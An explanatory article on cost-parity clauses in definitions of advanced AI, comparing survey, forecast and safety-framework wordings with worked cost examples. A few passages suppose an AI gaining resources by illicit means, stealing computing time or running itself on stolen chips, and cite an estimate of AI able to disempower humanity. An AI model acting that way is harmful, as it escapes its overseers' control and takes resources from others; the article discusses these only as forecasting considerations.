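# Cost-parity clauses: defining advanced AI by whether it works more cheaply than people

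## What is a cost-parity clause?

A cost-parity clause is the part of a definition of advanced AI that requires the AI to do its work at or below the cost of human workers. Such clauses matter mostly in forecasting, because predicting when "human-level" machines will arrive requires a definition of "human-level". The best-known example comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, run in 2016. Its central milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a 2023 survey that used the same wording. Respondents also read instructions to ignore any part of a task in which being human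 is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A related question, on full automation of labour (FAOL), applies the same test to whole occupations instead of tasks.

### What "more cheaply" adds to "better"

The term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) was in use before a cost clause was added to its definition. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, defining HLMI as a machine able to practise most professions "at least as well as a typical human". That definition doesn't mention cost, so a machine could qualify even if it cost far more than human workers. Grace and colleagues started from this wording and tightened it, requiring machines to do every task rather than most professions, and to do the work better and more cheaply than people. They also pointed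 out that surveys with looser definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Two surveys can therefore report different years for HLMI even if their respondents agree about how the technology will develop.

A machine can meet the quality condition without meeting the cost condition, or the reverse. A machine that outperformed every surgeon, lawyer and plumber but occupied a whole data centre for each hour of work would not be HLMI, because it would cost more than people doing the same work. AI Impacts (2014), a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI and later helped to run the surveys, described the opposite case, in which AI replaces all hairdressers and gives haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but very cheap. The group raised this as a puzzle about what "human-level" means. Under the HLMI wording, the machine fairly clearly doesn't qualify,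 because its haircuts are cheaper but not better.

A cost ratio measures the price half of the test. It is the cost of having AI do a task divided by the cost of having a person do the same task. If an AI run costs $30 and a person would cost $100, the ratio is 0.3. A ratio of 1 is parity, and at a ratio of 3 the AI costs three times as much as the person. Strictly read, "more cheaply" means a ratio below 1, though the difference between just under 1 and exactly 1 matters little in practice.

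The word "every" matters a good deal. If R(t) is the ratio of machine cost to human cost on task t, HLMI requires R(t) < 1 for each task, as well as better work on each. A low average ratio is not enough, so the cost condition is met only once the last task becomes cheaper for machines than for people. A system that handles 999 tasks at a hundredth of the human price and the thousandth at twice the human price has not reached HLMI, however much money it would save an employer overall.

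Two other parts of the wording affect the price comparison. The first is "unaided". Read literally, it excludes work that a person has to supervise or finish, even if the machine and supervisor together cost less than a person working alone. The second is the instruction about feasibility. The machine only has to be able to do the work for less, so the milestone can be reached even if hospitals don't buy it, or if professional licensing or customers' habits delay its use. One difficulty is that the price of a system nobody sells can only be estimated. The FAOL wording goes further and requires only that machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply.

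### Human-level at any cost, and at human cost

AI Impacts drew the distinction behind cost-parity clauses two years before the first survey, observing that people use "human-level" AI in two ways. Some mean AI that can reproduce human behaviour at any cost and any speed. Others mean AI that can take a human's place, which requires it to be as cheap as a human and usable in the same situations. An AI that reproduced human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level only in the first sense.

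If the ten-billion-dollar machine imitates a person who costs an employer $100,000 a year, the ratio is 100,000. Building the machine would be an extraordinary scientific result, but it would have almost no direct effect on employment, since nobody would pay that much for one worker. A thousand copies would cost $10 trillion a year. At the human price, they would cost $100 million a year, which is well within the budget of a large company.

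The two meanings suit different questions, so neither is the correct one. AI Impacts considers human-level AI at human cost the relevant idea for questions about machines replacing people in the labour market, very fast economic growth, or an intelligence explosion through legitimate AI development. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. All of these depend on somebody finding it worthwhile to run the machines in large numbers. Human-level AI at any cost matters more for how people will react to such a machine, and for whether it might use illicit means to gain resources and cause destruction, since a system that steals its computing time does not have to be cheaper than a human worker.

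Katja Grace, who founded the survey series with colleagues, wrote in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that a machine which replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost could plausibly come years before one that does so at a human price. She added that the earlier machine should arguably be much less exciting economically. People often picture the two arriving together, she wrote, apparently because they have never separated the ideas.

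### Where the cost of an AI's work comes from

An AI model costs money at two stages. During training, the model learns from data, and during inference, the trained model produces an output from a given input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, defines the terms in roughly this way. The developer pays for training before the model does any useful work, while inference costs something on every task. Even a huge training cost becomes small per task when spread over enough tasks. If a model costs $1 billion to train and completes a billion tasks, its training cost is $1 per task. For that reason, comparisons with human workers usually begin with the inference cost.

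A model's inference cost, however, depends on how much computing power developers let it use on a problem. Letting a model use more, typically by having it write out intermediate steps before it answers, has brought large gains on complex reasoning tasks. Bengio and colleagues call this technique inference-time scaling. Because the same model can do better work at a higher cost, a claim about its cost ratio is incomplete unless it also states the quality of the work.

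Customers usually pay for inference by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes and which include most of its intermediate reasoning. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for one of the strongest models on sale. The rate is much lower, $0.20 per million, for cache reads, which are input that the system has already processed and stored. This matters because a model working on a long job rereads the same material at many steps.

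At these prices, a $30 run might break down as follows. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a job in many steps with tools such as a code editor, reads a million tokens of new material for $8. During the job it also rereads ten million stored tokens for $2 and writes half a million tokens of reasoning, code and text for $20. Output makes up two thirds of the cost but less than a twentieth of the tokens. The price per token alone is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because a model with cheap tokens may need many more of them.

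Models like this one are frontier models, the most capable available at a given date. A frontier model of early 2024 is an ordinary model now. Frontier models tend to be the first to succeed at a difficult task, so whether a first success is also cheap often depends on their prices.

### Time horizon, and the human side of the ratio

The human side of the ratio depends on how long the task takes a person and what that person's time costs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measure of AI ability, the time horizon, on how long tasks take people. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled person needs.

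Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and recorded the times of those who succeeded. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks, about eight times each, and fitted a curve for each agent:

p = σ((log h − log t) · β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

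A two-hour horizon refers to the time human experts need for a task, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly self-contained work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project.

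A time horizon doesn't measure cost. METR limits the tokens an agent may use, but two agents with the same horizon could still have cost ratios of 0.05 and 5. To compare costs, Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 working hours. At that rate, a two-hour task costs about $287 in human pay. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human figure, or under $29 for a two-hour task. The resulting cost ratio favors the agents because it leaves out failed runs and the time someone would spend checking the work.

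### Why the clause matters to a forecast

Human-level AI at human cost cannot arrive before human-level AI at any cost, because any system that meets the first condition also meets the second. The gap between the two dates depends on the ratio of the AI's cost to a person's when AI first does the work at a human level.

Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and in 2030 an AI completes it for the first time at a cost of $10,000. The any-cost milestone falls in 2030. If the cost then halved every year, it would drop below $100 after about seven years, so the cost-parity milestone would fall in 2037. The ten-billion-dollar machine, which starts at 100,000 times the human cost, would need about 17 halvings. The yearly halving is only an illustration, and real prices may fall much faster or slower. If the first successful run in 2030 cost $30 instead of $10,000, both milestones would fall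 on the same day and the clause would not change the date.

Two forecasters who agree about everything technical can give dates for advanced AI that are years apart because only one has a price in mind. Survey respondents may differ in the same way, since the words "more cheaply" are easy to miss in a long question. In 2014 AI Impacts thought it hard to say much about the likely delay between human-level AI at any price and human-level AI at a human's price. Few computer applications then cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggested a short delay. But some cost far more, and an early human-level system might cost several orders of magnitude more than a human.

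Unlike the any-cost date, the human-cost date also depends on what people are paid. If the $100 worker's rate rises to $200, the $10,000 run needs one fewer halving in cost to reach parity, even though the machine hasn't changed.

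## Which definitions of advanced AI include a cost condition, and what is it for?

Many definitions of advanced AI outside the surveys have no cost condition. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet that standard no matter how much it cost. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as a system that can perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, which also covers skill and breadth but not cost.

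*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The test for it covers ten areas of ability, such as reasoning and memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. Speed is one of the ten, so a system would lose marks for being very slow but not for being very expensive. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues deliberately left out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

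A few proposals measure AGI in money without comparing machines with workers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it as AI that can start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when it would arrive. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", but added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) reported the exchange and noted that few AI researchers agree with Fridman's definition.

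A profit target partly reflects running costs, since profit is what remains after paying them. But it isn't tied to the price of human labour, and a narrow product that earned $100 from each of a billion customers would meet the target. AI Impacts points out a similar problem with judging machines by what buyers will pay. Companies already pay more for some machines than they would for a person, and in that sense a microscope might be "super-human", but it has none of the traits that make people interested in human-level AI.

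### Definitions that set a price

Replacement AI is the closest of the 2025 and 2026 definitions to the survey wording. Hendrycks and colleagues include it in a list of seven strategically important kinds of AI, and say it "performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably, rendering human labor economically obsolete". Unlike their AGI, it has to do physical work too. "Almost all" is looser than the "every" in high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so a system that remained too expensive for a handful of trades could still qualify. The other six kinds have no cost condition, including Recursive AI, which can carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human help.

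Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The level for automated AI research includes a cost condition. A model reaches it when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft at this level than at any other.

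"Approximately comparable" allows the AI to cost somewhat more than the people, and "all-inclusive" suggests that the human cost covers benefits, equipment, management and other overhead as well as wages. If a team of ten costs Google $10 million a year, an AI that did the same work for $11 million would presumably count, and one that needed $100 million would not. The same document has a lower level for AI that speeds up AI research, which has no cost condition and depends on whether progress has actually accelerated well beyond historical rates.

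The definition of a superhuman coder, a milestone in the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, limits cost without mentioning wages. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines it as an AI system that would let a company run 30 agents for each of its human research engineers "with 5% of their compute budget" (compute means computing power). On average, each agent must also complete the coding tasks involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

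Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and a compute budget of $10 billion a year. Five percent of the budget is $500 million, which has to pay for 30,000 agents, or about $16,700 each. Each agent does the work of 30 engineers, so a year of one engineer's work can cost up to about $560. If the compute budget were ten times larger, the highest price that satisfied the definition would also be ten times higher, even if the software and the engineers' pay stayed the same.

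Lifland and Jurkovic also say a superhuman coder does tasks 30 times faster and 30 times more cheaply than the best human researchers. By that standard, it could cost up to about $33,000 to do a year's work of an engineer who costs $1 million a year, which is 60 times the figure from the budget. The two versions would agree only if the company spent $600 million on compute for each engineer. Two people applying different sentences of the same forecast could therefore disagree about whether a superhuman coder had arrived.

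The same forecast also applies a cost condition to simpler achievements. When Lifland and Jurkovic extend METR's time horizons (the length of task that an AI can complete), they require the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. They also set a target score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and count it only if the model costs no more per task than a human.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by some of the same people, uses a milestone called the automated coder, which can do all of an AI project's coding work, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". The main wording specifies how much work the system must do, but not what share of the compute budget it may use.

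### Profit and the number of copies

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) studied how long it might take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He included a cost condition by counting only tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their engineering and workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it.

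This is a different test from a cost ratio below 1. Suppose an AI processes insurance claims at half the cost of the staff, saving an insurer $200,000 a year, but the insurer would have to spend $5 million rebuilding its software. The cost ratio is 0.5, yet the change would take 25 years to pay for itself. Or suppose a factory loses $50,000 for each day a machine is broken. An AI that finds the fault in an hour for $8,000 is a better purchase than an engineer who charges $4,000 but needs a week.

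Davidson also separates AI that could readily *perform* a task from AI that could readily *automate* it. Automating a task requires enough running copies to replace every person who does it. If a million people do a job and the available chips can run only 50,000 copies, AI can perform the job but can't automate it, however little each copy costs. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. The weights determine how much a task counts towards the 20% or the 100%, but not the wage that the AI has to undercut.

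A requirement for many copies can work as a hidden cost condition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" for a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. In his description, which appears in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gives no price, but he says the computers used for training could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If those computers cost $50 billion a year and ran five million copies, each copy would cost $10,000 a year. At 10 times human speed or more, a human year of work would then cost at most $1,000, far less than most professionals earn.

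Redwood Research, an AI safety group, doubts that even this many copies could take over all remote office work at once. It tentatively estimates that they could automate more than a quarter of American remote white-collar work if their owners chose to use the computing power that way.

| Definition | Cost compared with | Tasks covered | Date of wages or prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (surveys of AI researchers) | Human workers | Every task | Not stated |
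| "Readily" perform or automate (Davidson) | Profit after the cost of adapting the organisation | A share of cognitive tasks | Not stated; 2020 values for weighting tasks only |
| Superhuman coder (Lifland and Jurkovic) | 5% of the company's compute budget | Coding for AI research | The company's budget and staff at the time |
| Replacement AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Human labour | Almost all tasks, including physical ones | Not stated |
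| Automated AI research (*Frontier Safety Framework*) | All-inclusive cost of a Google research team | The work of any team improving AI | Not stated |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | No price, but millions of fast copies | Most intellectual fields, through a computer | None |
| $100 billion in profit (OpenAI and Microsoft, reportedly) | Revenue | Any | None |
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | Nothing | Most economically valuable work | None |
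| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Nothing | Ten areas of cognitive ability | None |

### Arguments for a cost condition

The main argument for a cost condition, which follows from AI Impacts' distinction, is that AI changes jobs and growth only when it is profitable to run many copies. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since output is roughly $100 trillion and about half of it goes to human labour. That estimate assumes that firms use the AI wherever it is profitable. If the AI did $10 trillion of work but used up $10 trillion of chips and electricity, the world would be little richer, at least at first.

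Cost also limits AI research done by AI, because the computing power a company uses to run AI researchers is not available for their experiments or for training new models. The superhuman coder's 5% limit leaves 95% of the compute for these other uses. Without such a limit, a company could satisfy the definition by using all its chips to run automated engineers, leaving none to test their ideas.

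Stating a budget also gives evaluators a point at which to stop testing. A model can do better work when developers spend more on running it, so an evaluator who finds that it fails with $100 of computing power can't rule out that it would succeed with $1 million. The cost of having a person do the work is a sensible limit when the question is about jobs.

### Arguments against a cost condition

A cost condition can make a definition leave out dangerous systems. A system that costs far more than human workers could still design a weapon or break into a power grid, so a safety threshold that applies only once AI costs no more than human workers could come too late. The *Frontier Safety Framework* partly guards against this with alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind sets slightly earlier than the critical levels.

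The framework's misuse levels don't compare AI with human labour. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for "low to medium resourced actors", so money matters only as the attacker's budget. That seems to fit the risk better than a comparison with human wages would, because a system that costs more than a professor's salary could still be dangerous if a terrorist group can afford it.

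Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about a draft of his report, is relevant to whether economic measures give enough warning. He estimated about a 15% chance that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when someone first built AI that could disempower humanity. He called this figure especially uncertain. His reasons included that progress could be very fast, adoption could be slow, and AI companies might prefer to improve their best systems instead of selling them. He also expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks before it could disempower humanity.

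The estimate only partly supports the case against cost conditions. It concerns what AI actually adds to the economy, and a system much cheaper than people can still add little if few firms have started using it. A definition based on feasibility, like that of HLMI, would count such a system immediately. The 15% figure is therefore stronger evidence against waiting for visible economic effects than against a cost-parity clause.

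Costs are also hard to measure. Lifland and Jurkovic looked at METR's cost data and judged that AI agents were about 30 times cheaper than people in the median case, but perhaps only five to ten times cheaper on average, because a minority of expensive runs raises the average cost. If a definition required AI to be 20 times cheaper, these agents would meet it on the median but not on the average. Someone applying the definition would also have to decide whether to use the price that customers pay or the developer's own cost, which outsiders usually can't see. The ratio also changes whenever wages change. Davidson lists cost among the weaknesses of measuring AI by the share of tasks it can perform, because that measure doesn't specify how much the AI may spend on each task.

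### A top researcher at $10,000 an hour

If an AI system matches a top researcher's hourly output and costs $10,000 an hour, running one copy for a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million. If the human researcher costs an employer $2 million a year, or $1,000 an hour, the AI costs 10 times as much.

The system is too expensive to count as HLMI or Replacement AI, and it would reach Google DeepMind's level for automated research only if Google's researchers were ten times as expensive. Its price would not prevent it from meeting the AGI definitions in OpenAI's Charter or by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would need abilities well beyond research. It would be Recursive AI if it could run the whole cycle of AI development alone.

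Suppose the company with 1,000 engineers and $10 billion of compute had this system. Five percent of the budget would buy 25 copies, while the superhuman coder definition requires the output of 900,000 engineers. Even the whole budget would buy only 500 copies, leaving nothing for experiments. Adding 25 excellent researchers to a staff of 1,000 would be useful, but it wouldn't start an intelligence explosion, and no one at the company would lose their job to a machine that costs ten times as much. The cost condition gives the right answer on these questions, whereas a definition without one would imply that a transformation had begun when it hadn't.

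The system would pass Davidson's profitability test for a few tasks. For example, if a problem worth $100 million to a drug company took 1,000 hours of research, the AI would solve it for $10 million and a human could solve it for $1 million. The company would choose the AI only if no suitable researcher were available or if speed mattered, since ten copies working in parallel might finish in 100 hours.

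The result is different for a government that wants a new cyberweapon. It could buy 5,000 hours of the system's work for $50 million, which many states could afford. Comparing that price with a researcher's salary may not make sense, because the best researchers might refuse the work at any price. A forecaster using a cost-parity clause would say the milestone was still some way off, even though the government was already using the system.

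A high running cost still limits some dangers. If an AI chip rents for $3 an hour, each copy of a system that costs $10,000 an hour to run needs more than 3,000 chips. An AI that tried to run itself on stolen computers would have to take over thousands of chips without anyone noticing, which is much harder than hiding on a few. This danger depends on how much hardware each copy needs, so it would grow as that amount fell, whatever researchers were earning.

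## How do AI researchers read "better and more cheaply" in surveys?

A researcher who gives a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should consider price as well as ability, because the definition includes both. It is hard to tell whether most respondents do. The evidence is mostly indirect and comes from how much the dates change when the question is worded differently.

### Three surveys and two ways of asking

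Grace and colleagues have published results from three surveys. In 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2022 they surveyed researchers from the same two conferences and received 738 replies. In October 2023 they expanded the survey to five conferences and a journal, offered participants $50, and received 2,778 replies. Response rates ranged from 15% to 21%. For the 2023 survey, they also checked whether people who didn't respond held different views, and found no evidence of a difference that would change the results much.

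Some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, and others estimated when full automation of labour (FAOL) would. The survey defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations, meaning that for any of them "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". The definitions of HLMI and FAOL both include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

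| Survey | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The original 2016 paper put FAOL 122 years away, which would be 2138. The journal version of the later paper gives 2136. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

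Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two versions are logically equivalent. Someone who thinks HLMI has an even chance of being feasible within 30 years should answer "30" to the 50% question in the first version. In the second, they should give less than 50% for 20 years and more than 50% for 40.

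Respondents' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023 the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The fixed-years group also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally, which gives a combined forecast of 24 years, or 2047.

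To combine the answers, they fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then average the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which the average F(t) reaches 50%. Few respondents may think the milestone has an even chance of arriving by then. For example, the average would be 50% if half of them gave a 0% chance of arrival by that year and the other half gave 100%.

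Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that respondents' probabilities of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. The gap between FAOL and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting did not create it. When respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, the median answer put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away and an even chance of FAOL 70 years away. When they were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

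### The same clause, decades apart

The gap is odd because HLMI looks at least as hard to reach as FAOL. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation better and more cheaply too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet respondents in all three surveys put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI.

The 2016 answers about a single job show the same thing. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected an even chance of HLMI within 30 years, but an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher only within 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines would do every task involved in AI research better and more cheaply than people for half a century or more before they could do the job.

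Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but one possibility they list is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If that explains much of the gap, the people who dated FAOL must have put a lot of weight on wars or collapses that delay research by decades. That seems unlikely, although a few very late dates can raise an average a lot.

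The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last. Having just thought of the hardest case, they may have had it in mind when they answered the general question. The HLMI respondents were not asked about particular jobs first.

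The preprint of the 2023 results adds two explanations from the designers' experience testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task. They may also assume that FAOL requires employers to adopt the machines, despite the instruction to the contrary. The journal version omits both explanations and says only that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the designers did.

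The jobs that respondents named as the last to be automated count somewhat against the physical-work explanation. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare includes some physical work, such as surgery, but the building trades were not in the top five.

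Misreadings of the adoption instruction are easier to document, because one has been published. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question tells respondents to ignore deployment. If professional analysts with the paper in front of them can misread the question this way, a researcher answering an online questionnaire could too.

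The cost clause might contribute to differences in survey answers, because respondents may count different costs. Someone who imagines a machine doing one task may count a few minutes of computing, while someone who imagines replacing a surgeon may add the robot, its maintenance and insurance. None of the surveys tests this.

Whatever the cause, two questions with the same cost clause produced dates of 2047 and 2116. Respondents seem to react strongly to the general picture a question calls up, such as "tasks" or "occupations", and there is little sign that they consider its conditions one by one. They may still have noticed the price, but the effect of two words would be hard to see among differences this large. In the earlier example of a $10,000 run that halves in cost each year, the clause delays the milestone by about seven years, less than half the 17-year difference between the two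 ways of asking.

Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey results. Seven gave a date for at least one of the two milestones, and six of those gave only the date for HLMI. He prefers to treat the two questions as versions of one, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

### Questions about single tasks have no price

Another section of the same questionnaire sets no cost condition. It asks when AI will be able to do each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. A task counts as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to. Folding laundry would therefore count even if a lab had to spend $500 million on a robot to fold one basket.

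Each respondent in 2023 estimated when four of the tasks would become feasible for machines, which gave around 250 forecasts per task. Respondents expected all but six of the tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected it to take 17 years before a machine could physically wire a new house, 19 before one could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 before one could prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Their longest estimate was 27 years, for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.

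Comparing forecasts with and without a cost condition doesn't reliably show how long respondents expected costs to take to fall. They expected a machine that could wire a house, at any price, in 2040, and HLMI, which must do everything more cheaply than people, in 2047. That might suggest they allowed seven years for costs to fall. But their Millennium Prize forecast, which also has no price limit, is 2050, three years after HLMI. This may be because HLMI only has to be better than people at mathematics, and people rarely solve such problems. Even so, a respondent who expected machines to need 22 years to produce publishable theorems with no limit on spending, and 24 years to reach HLMI, can hardly have expected cost to add much delay.

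### What the wording leaves open

A respondent who takes "more cheaply" seriously has to decide whose wage the machine must beat, because the definition doesn't specify. Suppose a system transcribes legal recordings for $10 an hour. It is cheaper than a typist in Chicago who earns $25, but more expensive than an equally good typist abroad who earns $4. "Human workers" could mean the typical worker, the workers an employer would actually hire, or the cheapest person anywhere who can do the job. The definition also doesn't specify which year's wages to use, and wages may change a lot by 2047.

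The cost of developing the machine might or might not count. Suppose 500 people worldwide restore church organs, at $60,000 a year each, and a company could develop a machine to do it for $1 billion. Over ten years the machines would do 5,000 worker-years of restoration, so development alone would cost $200,000 per worker-year, far more than a person. If only the running cost counts, and that is $10,000 per worker-year, the machine is much cheaper. For a job that millions of people do, the development cost would hardly matter. Since the milestones cover every task or every occupation, rare jobs could determine when they are reached.

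For physical work, the cost of a machine includes its body as well as its intelligence. "Every task" includes wiring houses, so HLMI seems to require affordable robots. A robot that costs $400,000 and works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $40 an hour before electricity and repairs, which is more than an electrician who costs $30 an hour. If the same robot works 4,000 hours a year for five years, it costs $20 an hour, which is less than the electrician. A respondent who thinks only of software would overlook the cost of robots and might give a much earlier date.

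The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" is harder to apply to price than to ability, because prices depend on adoption. A laboratory's only surgical robot might have cost $20 million to make, while a factory making thousands could perhaps sell each one for $200,000. The FAOL phrase "could be built" suggests that respondents should use the factory price. But the factory would exist only if many hospitals bought robots, and respondents are told not to consider whether they would.

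### Surveys that word the cost differently

If respondents weighed the cost clause heavily, surveys without it should produce earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that offers a partial comparison. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task". This definition doesn't mention cost, but it also differs from the definition with the cost clause by allowing a tenth of tasks to remain beyond machines and by being more specific about which human they have to beat.

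The 289 researchers who answered the 2019 survey gave its milestone an even chance of arriving by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 HLMI answers with the same statistical method, they got 2058. Both groups put their milestone a little over 40 years away, though the 2016 definition required machines to be cheaper than people at every task, while the 2019 definition ignored price and left out the hardest tasks. The extra conditions may still have affected the forecasts, because the surveys were three years apart and had different respondents. If researchers had become more pessimistic by 2019, the looser definition could have offset the change.

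The 2019 survey also put the original wording, including the cost clause, to people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 49 gave usable answers to both surveys. The date by which they gave a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. The 2076 date is 16 years later than the new sample's, which at first sight suggests that the cost clause and the other strict conditions account for the difference.

There are good reasons to doubt that. The 49 had already given a later date than the full 2016 group when both saw the same wording. Researchers who answered again were less likely than those who didn't to have studied in Asia (14% against 29%), and researchers who studied in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. The sample is so small that even the 14-year shift in the group's own answers isn't statistically significant. The two definitions also differ in several ways, so we couldn't tell how much of the difference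 came from price.

A 2025 forecasting survey gave HLMI yet another definition: AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no cost condition (described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). The median forecast was 2030, 17 years before the date in the 2023 survey. This gap can't simply be attributed to the missing cost clause, because the definition also leaves out physical work and the respondents were a very different group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, in what it admits is an oversimplification, as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

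The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses a much more explicit cost condition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 wave, which defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, with an inference cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

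This definition settles several questions that the HLMI wording leaves open. Only the cost of running the system counts, not the cost of building it. Robots don't matter. The system has to be on sale, so it has a price to look up. The definition still doesn't specify the country or year of the "equivalent" labour. The limit of five times the human cost is also much looser than parity. A system that does a $100 job for $450 would qualify as AGI here but fail the HLMI test.

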